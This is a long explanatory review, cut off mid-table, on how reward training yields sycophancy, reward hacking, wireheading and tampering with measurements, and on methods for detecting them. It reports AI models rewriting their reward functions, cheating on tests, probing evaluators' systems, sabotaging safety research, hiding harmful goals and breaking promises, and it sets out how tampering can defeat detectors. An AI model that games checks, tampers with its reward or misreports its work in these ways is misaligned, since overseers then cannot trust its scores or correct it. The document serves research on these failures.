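*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), by researchers at Meta, provides the best recent support. For three sets of human preferences, the researchers calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The preferences came from paid raters in HH-RLHF, website users in Chatbot Arena, and people in five countries in Community Alignment, which was collected to study differences in values.

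| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All claims** | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| **True factual claims** | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| **Invalid moral or personal claims** | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In two of the three datasets, it is stronger when the user has the facts right than when the user makes an invalid moral claim, as we would expect from sensible raters. The exception is Chatbot Arena, which is also the source of one of the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

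However, a weak preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a chatbot. Suppose users often state a particular false belief, and 59% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The reward model will score the agreeing answer about 0.36 higher. If the original chatbot agrees half the time and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the formula for the ideal solution multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.36/0.2}$, or about 6. The trained chatbot then agrees about 86% of the time.

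The effect of training depends heavily on how often the original chatbot agrees with the false belief. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same training raises this to about 6%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training increases sycophancy when agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers, and that the effect nearly vanishes when the original model already assigns a high probability to the correct answer. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with false beliefs above correcting them, though not on every prompt.

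Approval is usually a good guide, but that doesn't make it safe to optimise heavily for it. Not all sycophancy comes from raters, either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training.

### Narrowing the gap

For some tasks, developers can check the result instead of relying on human approval. They can run a program against a large set of tests or compare an answer with a known solution, as Wen and colleagues did when they rewarded correctness. This method is only as reliable as the checks. A program that passes two easy tests may still be wrong, and a program o3 wrote for METR looked up the right answer in the scoring system's memory.

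Choosing and instructing raters differently may help where no such check exists. Raters for Community Alignment often marked down agreement with invalid claims, whereas Chatbot Arena's users rewarded it. The two groups also saw different questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't show that better instructions caused the difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend checking the mix of true and false claims in preference data, so that a chatbot doesn't see so many true claims that it learns to always agree.

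Developers can also correct the reward model. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic than it was at the start. Another approach is to collect fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes, so that raters see any new ways it exploits the reward model. The 2022 formula predicts that this reduces over-optimisation, but new ratings won't correct an error that raters keep making.

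Replacing human raters with an AI judge can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose written instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values.

AI can also help people judge answers. In a 2024 study of debate, Akbir Khan and colleagues used questions from the same reading dataset as Wen and colleagues. Two models argued for opposite answers, and people who could not read the passage decided which was right. They chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges, whereas a more persuasive model misled people in Wen and colleagues' experiments. The difference is probably that each debater had an opponent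 that could point out its errors.

Debate between models has been most convincing on questions that have a known right answer and a passage the debaters can quote. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to shout at their sister gives only their own side of the story, and a second model would have no passage to quote to dispute that account.

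## When does pursuing an indicator turn into tampering with it?

A chatbot that flatters its raters earns its ratings from people who have read its answers. If it could access the computer that stores those ratings, it could change them directly. Both methods raise the score without helping anyone, but flattery influences the raters' judgment, while editing the ratings changes the record of that judgment before it is turned into a reward.

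### From the world to the reward

Suppose a clinic uses an AI to run its waiting room and rewards it when patients smile. A camera films the patients, a program counts the smiles, and the training software turns the count into a reward. The AI could get more reward by changing any part of this chain:

| What the AI changes | In the waiting room | In other work |
|---|---|---|
| **The world** | It shortens the wait | A chatbot pads its answers |
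| **The person who shows the indicator** | It forces patients' faces into smiles | A chatbot bribes its raters |
| **The sensor** | It points the camera at a poster of smiling people | A coding model edits the tests that its program has to pass |
| **The recorded score** | It changes the count from 12 smiles to 60 | A sales agent records a sale that nobody made |
| **The reward signal** | It sets its own reward to the maximum | A game-playing agent does the same |

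The clinic wants the AI to change the world, but some changes to the world are reward hacking. For example, the robot that put its hand between the camera and an object moved only its hand, and the camera recorded the scene accurately. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, interfered with a sensor when it disabled the mechanism that would have timed its program. Hibbard admitted in 2012 that his AI would modify humans, who are the ones showing the indicator.

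The later in the chain the AI interferes, the less it depends on the patients. It still needs them if it forces smiles, but not if it uses a poster, and an AI that sets its own reward doesn't need the clinic either. Researchers call this last case wireheading, after experiments published in 1954 in which rats with electrodes in their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

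### Where researchers draw the line

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, offer a useful test for tampering. Hold the state of the world fixed and ask whether the action still changes what the grader observes. If $a$ is the action, $s'$ the resulting state and $o$ the observation, an action is "task-focused" when

$$P(o\mid s',a)=P(o\mid s').$$

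A shorter wait passes this test because it changes the camera's picture only by changing the patients. Turning the camera towards a poster fails. A forced smile passes if patients' faces count as part of the state of the world, because the camera correctly records a smile, but it fails if only patients' feelings count.

Africa and Ting call any failure of this test wireheading, which they treat as a type of reward hacking. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised agents, also uses the word for control of the sensors. The table uses it more narrowly, for control of the reward signal alone.

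*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) calls bad behaviour "reward gaming" if it scores well under the reward rule the developers wrote, and "reward tampering" if it would score badly under that rule but the AI receives a high reward anyway. The paper uses "measurement tampering" for purposeful interference with several measurements at once.

By these definitions, an AI that fakes the presence of a diamond is gaming the rule if the rule gives a point when a diamond appears to be present, and tampering with the reward if the rule gives a point when a diamond is actually present. One critic found these distinctions too slippery, which is fair, since rewording the rule shouldn't change what the AI has done. But the remedy does depend on where the fault is. Africa and Ting point out that a better-designed reward can fix a poor indicator, whereas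 an AI that controls its own measurements could defeat any reward that depends on them.

### The delusion box

An agent that can tamper with its indicator may have no reason to. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau used an imaginary device called a delusion box to explore which agents would tamper. The box sits between the agent and the world and can alter everything the agent observes. At first it passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at any time.

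Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

- **A reinforcement-learning agent** wants reward, which is part of what it observes. It programs the box to show the maximum reward.
- **A goal-seeking agent** wants to observe signs that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better. It fakes the signs if that is quicker than reaching the goal.
- **A prediction-seeking agent** wants to predict what it will observe. It programs the box to show something very predictable.
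- **A knowledge-seeking agent** wants to learn about its environment. It doesn't keep using the box, because observations that it wrote itself teach it nothing.

The reinforcement-learning agent needs to be fairly confident that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects from honest work if there is a box. If it tries to use the box, it can expect at least $p$. If it doesn't, it can expect at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, even if a world without a box would give it full reward. So it will use the box at the latest when

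$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. That threshold rises to 91% if honest work yields 0.9.

An agent may also have a reason to look for a way to tamper. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an operator who judges an agent's work and types in its reward. The agent's experience fits two explanations: it earns reward by satisfying the operator, or it earns whatever number someone enters at the keyboard. Both predict the same rewards until something interferes with the keyboard. An ordinary agent that reasons by probabilities would gain from interfering once, because it would learn which explanation to rely on.

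An agent that gives itself maximum reward may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also looked at a simplified case in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. There, the best plan for a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box is identical to the best plan for an agent whose only goal is to survive. The agent with the box gets full reward for as long as its code is intact, so it only has to protect the code. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* suggests that wireheading securely could require control over all existing infrastructure.

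These conclusions are about agents that want reward by definition, and a trained system may want something else. Hibbard argued in 2012 that an agent whose goal refers to its model of the world, rather than to its observations, would have no reason to delude itself. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, agree that this holds under some conditions, but construct goals of this kind that favour self-delusion. A goal about the world therefore gives some protection against self-delusion but does not rule it out.

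### Causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to find incentives to tamper. A diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for what the agent is trying to maximise, and others for whatever lies between them. Arrows show which nodes affect which others.

In the waiting room, let $A$ be the AI's action, $H$ how the patients feel, $C$ the camera's picture, $F$ the program that scores the picture, and $R$ the reward. Three paths lead from the action to the reward:

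$$A\to H\to C\to R,\qquad A\to C\to R,\qquad A\to F\to R.$$

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) gives a rule for reading such a diagram. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a path runs from its decision, through that thing, to what it wants. Here the AI can have a reason to influence the patients' feelings, as the clinic intended. It can also have a reason to fake the picture (tampering with the reward function's input) or to rewrite the scoring program (tampering with the reward function itself).

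If the clinic puts the scoring program where the AI can't reach it, the arrow from $A$ to $F$ disappears, and so does the incentive to rewrite the program. The AI could still tamper with the camera. Designers can also remove an incentive to tamper by changing what the agent tries to maximise. Everitt and colleagues describe principles for doing this that together cover both kinds of tampering.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If the camera is bolted to the ceiling and easy to inspect, faking the picture may take more effort than cheering up the patients. The diagram also depends on what its makers know. If the scoring program has a security flaw that nobody has noticed, the makers will leave out an arrow that should be there.

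### When tampering always pays

Africa and Ting prove that tampering is the best choice for a reward-maximising agent under these assumptions:

- Every reward lies between 0 and 1.
- Tampering always gives the full reward of 1.
- Honest work gives an average reward of at most $r$, which is less than 1.
- The agent can tamper in every situation.

As before, let the discount factor $\gamma$ set how much weight the agent gives to the future. An agent that tampers at every step collects $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the most that any agent can get. An agent that works honestly now gets at most $r$ at this step. From the next step on it can get at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ today. The advantage of tampering now is therefore at least

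$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r>0.$$

So the agent should tamper at once, however much it cares about the future. Hibbard's remedy of giving heavy weight to the long term doesn't prevent this.

The result depends mostly on the assumptions that tampering takes no effort and is never punished. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, tampering earns 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Honest work forever is then worth 8, and tampering forever is worth 10. But if each act of tampering has a 10% chance of being noticed, after which the agent gets no more reward, tampering is worth $1/(1-0.9\times0.9)$, or about 5.3. A detection rate of 3% is enough to make honest work the better plan here, but the rate would have to stay above about that level as the agent got better at hiding its tampering.

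### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting then tested the idea on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three arrangements. In the first, the reward was an outside score. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside score. In the third, the reward was the model's grade of its own answer.

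On summarisation, when the models' grades counted as reward, they exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grades didn't count, the gap was about 0.55. The models were therefore overconfident even without the reward, and rewarding their grades added about 0.37 to the gap.

Rewarding models based on their own grades also harmed their work. Llama's summaries scored about 0.20 with an external reward and about 0.05 when the reward came from its own grades, even though that reward rose to about 0.95. In film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, self-grading for reward inflated the grades by only about 0.20. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while grading itself too highly, so a model can learn both to do the task and to inflate its grades.

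The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Good summaries often score well below 1, so some of the 0.55 gap may come from the scale rather than from overconfidence. The scale can't explain the difference between the two arrangements, since both used it.

The researchers had asked the models for a grade, so the models didn't have to discover a way to tamper. The experiment shows that training will lead models to exploit this kind of access when they have it. Keeping the grades separate from the reward removed most of the problem, but Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway if it understood that the grades could affect whether people use it.

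### The diamond in the vault

People can sometimes catch tampering by looking at what the AI did, but an AI may use plans that are too complicated for them to follow. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this with an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. The AI includes a predictor, which predicts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

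Some of those actions may keep the diamond safe. Others may let a thief replace it with a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. The video looks the same in each case. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the fact that the camera would stop showing the real room. Christiano and colleagues, then at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, ask how people could get that information.

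The obvious approach is to train an extra part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the right answers in simple cases where they can tell what happened, hoping the reporter will also answer correctly in complicated ones. But at least two reporters would fit the training data: a "direct translator", which puts the predictor's conclusions into human terms, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

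| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| **The diamond is there and the video shows it** | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| **The diamond has gone and the video shows an empty stand** | "No" | "No" |
| **The diamond has gone but the video shows a diamond** | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the last case separates the human simulator from the direct translator, and the training data exclude it because people can't label it reliably. If a few such cases slip in, training favours the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a fake diamond fools them in 50. The human simulator agrees with every label, while the direct translator agrees with 99.5% of them.

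This is the same problem as with smiles and happiness, except that belief is the indicator and truth is the value. It is a clearer case because, unlike with happiness, people agree on what it means for a diamond to be in a room.

More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend them. But they don't want to rely on cameras, because a capable enough AI might fool any number of them. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a method if anyone can describe a plausible model that would defeat it. This standard is good for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often training would produce a human simulator in practice.

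The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed training strategy and how it could fail. A human simulator's answers depend only on what the video shows, while a direct translator's answers also depend on hidden events, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could earn that reward by picking at random among the situations that fit the video, which would make its answers more varied but no more accurate.

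### A benchmark for detecting tampering

Roger and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research built four test datasets for this problem. Each example combines a text with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In the diamond dataset, the text is a short computer program in which a protector and a robber act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check for something as shiny as a diamond, something as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond".

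The measurements always match the truth in the trusted data but sometimes don't in the untrusted data, where the detector never sees the true answers during training. When all the measurements are positive, an example is a "real positive" if the diamond is present and a "fake positive" if it is gone. For instance, in a fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has rigged the other two checks. The diamond dataset has 5,000 trusted examples for training and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which about 2,000 are fake positives.

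The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then tried several ways of getting the truth out of it, mostly with probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** teaches a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree. The researchers hoped it would also recognise tampering that fooled every measurement.
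- **Dirtiness probing** teaches a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that the fake ones look stranger than the real ones.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes information about whether all the measurements are positive, then looks for what else identifies a diamond in the trusted data.
- **Exclusion fine-tuning** trains the model further on whether all the measurements are positive, but leaves out the untrusted positives, so that it has less reason to learn from signs of tampering.

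A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | What the detector has to judge | Results |
|---|---|---|
| **Diamond in a vault** | Whether the diamond is still there | All four methods beat simple baselines. Probing for tampering scored 93%, dirtiness probing 91% and exclusion fine-tuning 89% |
| **Generated stories** | Whether an AI in a story will make its profit target or only fool the auditor | The three probing methods beat the baselines, but exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
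| **Text properties** | Whether a text meets a condition that triggers certain edits | Probing for tampering and dirtiness probing beat the baselines |
| **Function correctness** | Whether a program that passes its tests is correct | No method beat the simplest baselines |

A probe trained on the true answers did better than every method on the first three datasets. Its lead on the diamond dataset is hard to judge, because Roger and colleagues describe it as large in one place and small in another. On the function correctness dataset, the model was poor at predicting the test results, so there may have been little for the methods to find.

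The best overall method relies on evidence from failed tampering. Suppose an AI tries to fool three cameras and has an 80% chance with each. It fools all three about 51% of the time, and the cameras disagree about 48% of the time. If its chance with each rises to 99%, it fools all three 97% of the time, and the cameras disagree only 3% of the time. Examples for training the probe therefore become scarce just as the AI becomes more dangerous. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could produce more examples by deliberately fooling some of the measurements.

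They also found a way to break this method. In one version of the stories, the text states whether the auditor will find evidence of tampering. The probe then seems to learn whether the auditor will find evidence instead of whether tampering occurs, so a new indicator has replaced the old one. In that version, training the whole model from scratch worked much better than adding a probe.

The researchers wrote the mismatches into the programs or prompted a model to write them into the stories, so no AI tampered with anything to produce these data. They also did not train an AI to avoid detection, which developers might do by accident if they rewarded a system for passing the detector.

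### When honest measurements disagree

Roger and colleagues think that detecting tampering would let people supervise powerful AI on many tasks. For example, an AI that runs a power plant could buy electricity and resell it, or hack the meters, instead of generating power. Several independent measurements could establish whether the plant was running, as long as the AI did not tamper with them.

One critic replied that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. Roger and colleagues concede part of this. Their approach covers concrete outcomes that people can check soon after the AI acts, and they doubt it would work for research whose value becomes clear only when it is finished.

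Tampering is also hard to detect when the value is happiness. A clinic could combine smiles, surveys and the opinions of patients' friends, but these often disagree even when nobody has interfered with them, so a disagreement isn't good evidence of a problem the way it is between two cameras. Measurements in the text and function datasets can also disagree by chance or because of an honest mistake, and the methods did worse on those datasets.

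Another reader asked what would happen if the AI at the power plant kept every reading accurate but took control of other systems to stop people from shutting the plant down. The researchers answered that a gradual takeover would probably leave measurable traces, but a takeover carried out in a few actions would need a different safeguard.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since looked for a method that doesn't depend on measurements conflicting. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to separate cases where the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond is there from cases where it predicts one because someone will fake the picture. If the model produces the prediction through an unusual internal process, that could be a warning even when every camera shows a diamond. This is a research direction rather than a working detector.

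### Tampering by language models

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, notes that this happened in less than 1% of cases and that ordinary training may never resemble this series of environments. But neither further training against gaming nor training to be harmless eliminated the behaviour.

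In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, would game a chess task without special training. The review rates this evidence as only weakly plausible, partly because the researchers tried few variations of their instructions and defined the behaviour imprecisely.

Later, broader evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which tested leading models of 2025 in eight settings, five of which didn't involve coding. Every model took unintended actions in most of the settings to get a high score. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often.

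The settings involve different parts of the chain. In one, a customer-service agent has to send every customer a link to rate its work. Some models sent the link less often to angry customers, which left each rating accurate but biased the average. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count, which falsifies the score. Human employees often use the same tricks, and neither requires control of the reward signal.

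Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training, which rewards models for solving problems such as mathematics and coding. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because so much of the training involved code. Telling a model not to use a particular trick, or letting it give up on an impossible task, reduced gaming substantially but did not end it.

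### Cheating in safety tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden sequence of letters and numbers in a simulated computer system. The rules allow it to attack only some parts of the system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat.

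The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI had set up a test wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

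Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall as models became more capable, which suggests that the details of training matter more than capability. AISI used another AI model to detect cheating, and it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. Staff also review transcripts by hand, and as far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has affected its published results.

AISI's definition of cheating covers more than tampering. A model that looks up an answer online doesn't interfere with the measurement, but its score no longer reflects the ability the test was meant to measure. A model that tries to get the answer out of the testing software comes closer to tampering. AISI doesn't assume in either case that the model meant to deceive anyone.

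When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may have misunderstood the rules. They often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, but some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

The effects of tampering could last longer in AI agents that improve themselves by rewriting the software around them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that such an agent keeps its changes from one round to the next. If it weakens a test in the third round, its score goes up, so the change looks like an improvement and stays. Every later version then only has to pass the weaker test.

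## How can one tell whether a model pursues the indicator or the value?

A model earns reward for good behaviour in training whether it cares about its task or about the reward. Theorists disagree about which of these goals training tends to produce, and researchers have recently begun to test this on language models.

### Does training by reward make a system want reward?

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a model usually does not pursue reward itself. He uses "reward optimizer" to mean a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

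Suppose an engineer trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. In Turner's account, each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot was not thinking about the button, so the press does not strengthen any thoughts about it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would reach the bin.

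This argument applies to policy gradient, a standard training method, when it is used on systems that don't plan with a learned model of the world. It also assumes that the robot forms its goals before it understands reward, and that its makers keep the button out of reach until then. Turner accepts that a system could develop a weaker, secondary interest in reward. Training on very varied tasks might encourage this, since reward is one of the few things that solving mazes and writing sonnets have in common.

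A common objection is that training should favour systems that want reward, because it selects those that get a lot of it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the bin is the only red object in the room, the same training favours robots that go to red objects.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. People send this agent a large reward to tell it that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that. It then has a reason to take control of the reward, like the agent in the previous section that interfered with its operator's keyboard.

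In a companion essay, Cohen (2022), in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, defends the six assumptions behind this conclusion:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its surroundings, including where its reward comes from.
2. It understands what it could gain or lose by learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical reward signal.
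4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest if winning is possible.

The fourth assumption depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.8 a day, a captured signal would yield 1, and testing whether the signal is what counts would use up one day's reward. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the signal is what counts. With a discount factor of 0.999, an extra 0.2 a day is worth about 200 in total, so the test is worth about 2. That is more than the 0.8 the agent would give up, so it should run the test. With a discount factor of 0.9, the test is worth only about 0.02, so it should not. Cohen accepts that the argument may not apply to short-sighted agents for this reason.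 It may also not apply to an agent that has only ever seen chess boards, since that agent would probably be strongly biased towards the idea that reward comes from winning at chess.

Cohen also replies directly to Turner with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 tries at each. To do well, the agent has to form theories about what produces reward and act on them. Cohen thinks an agent that learned this strategy would use it elsewhere too. Critics reply that a player can study the scoring rules because it wants to win and still have no interest in points that come from cheating.

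Cohen and Turner are largely describing different systems. Cohen's agent treats reward as information about its goal from the start, while Turner's is a collection of habits that reward has strengthened. Turner is right that reward is not a system's goal merely by definition, and Cohen is right that a very capable system will probably understand where its reward comes from. But neither point is enough to predict what a trained system will want once it understands this.

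Turner's original argument is weaker for language models, because they learn about reward from text before anyone rewards them. Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He has since conceded that such a model can have thoughts about reward from the beginning, and that training could then strengthen them. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer, and points out that the models in Carson Denison's experiments rewrote their reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

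### Good behaviour and honest answers

A model can also pursue reward without tampering with the reward signal. A reward-seeker bases its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards, so if it expects the grader to reward careful work, it will work carefully.

More varied training fixed the agent in CoinRun because the researchers could move the coin away from the end of the level. Developers can't separate reward-seeking from the intended goal this way, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants will follow the reward wherever they move it. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, training never penalises the reward-seeker. If the grader makes a mistake in one task out of 100, the reward-seeker scores higher on that task than a model with the intended goal, so training slightly favours reward-seeking.

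Asking the model about its goal isn't conclusive either, because raters like the answer "I want to help people." A model that pursues only ratings may not be lying when it says this, because it may have learned this description of itself in training and have no access to what steers its choices.

Some models give false answers about their goals. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on some of Anthropic's own programming tasks in which cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage AI safety research and cooperate with imaginary attackers, though nobody had trained it to do either. When the researchers asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately about harmful ones and then replied that it wanted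 to be helpful.

Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced the other bad behaviour. This suggests that the harm came partly from teaching the model to do something it understood was unwanted.

### Questions that separate the goals

Suppose an AI looks after patients and has access to a drug that makes miserable people smile. The table shows how three versions of the AI would behave.

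| | Aims at happiness | Aims at smiles | Aims at whatever the grader rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It could keep a lonely patient company** | Does so | Does so | Does so |
| **Someone asks whether a drugged smile is happiness** | "No" | "No", if it knows the difference | "No" |
| **It could give the drug, and believes the grader counts smiles** | Refuses | Gives it | Gives it |
| **It could give the drug, and believes the grader checks how patients feel** | Refuses | Gives it | Refuses |

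The case of the lonely patient can't show which goal the AI pursues, because it is an ordinary case where the smile and the happiness occur together. The question about drugged smiles separates the two, but a correct answer shows only that the AI knows the difference. The AI may still have no motive to act on that knowledge. For example, o3 cheated and told METR that this was not what the user wanted.

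The last two rows together distinguish all three versions. They require the AI to act, and they compare what it does under two different beliefs about its grader.

### Giving a model opposite beliefs

Stating a new belief in the prompt sometimes gets a model to adopt it. One user asked a partly trained version of o3 for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray note that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. But other models treated a stated grader preference as a trap and did what the user or developer wanted, reasoning that the real grader was looking for that. A reward-seeker can therefore pass such a test if it recognizes that it is being tested.

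In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed the beliefs by training instead. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, as if an invented claim were true. They then trained the model under study on these documents so that it would treat the claim as a fact. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer but never how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

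Teaching a model one new belief was not enough to show which goal it pursued, because a model that learns that graders like a certain programming style may adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

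The researchers therefore set the grader against another party in every test. Let $f$ be some feature of the model's work, such as building a list in one compact expression instead of a loop. Let $G$ be the grader and $D$ the other party, for instance the developer. One copy of the model learns that $G$ wants $f$ and $D$ wants the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of a copy's outputs that have the feature, then

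$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader and −100 for one that always sides with the developer. A gap of zero could mean that the two parties have equal influence, that neither has any, or that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

To average over different tasks, the researchers replace each $R$ with its log-odds, $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$. Otherwise, a feature that the model nearly always uses could add little to the gap. A rise from 98% to 99% is only one percentage point, but it roughly doubles the odds.

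### Checking the method on models with known goals

We can trust the gap only if it is accurate for models whose goals are already known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the party it had been trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points when the other party was the user.

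On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained, not to the method. They note that the original model already leaned towards the grader and that training did move it towards the user. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the result, so the sign of the gap is less trustworthy than a change in its size.

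A second check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Redwood had rewarded them for passing tests of their programs, and they had learned to edit the tests. On one style choice, averaged over three opposing parties, the gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The smaller rise fits Redwood's separate report that Kimi learned reward-seeking less thoroughly. The invented documents did not mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned to attend to the grader in general, as well as to edit tests.

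Reward hacking and reward-seeking don't always occur together. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) points out that a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering who checks them. A reward-seeker may also never cheat if it expects to be caught.

### How the gap changed while OpenAI trained o3

OpenAI had saved checkpoints of o3 from different stages of its capability training, before any safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested four of these checkpoints on three harmless style choices. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties in both directions, and averaged the results over 14 sets of programming tasks.

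From the earliest checkpoint to the latest, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gaps between the two sides changed much less, so a general increase in responsiveness to stated preferences does not fully explain the shift. The rise was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

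The next experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, based on about 300 attempts in each condition.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
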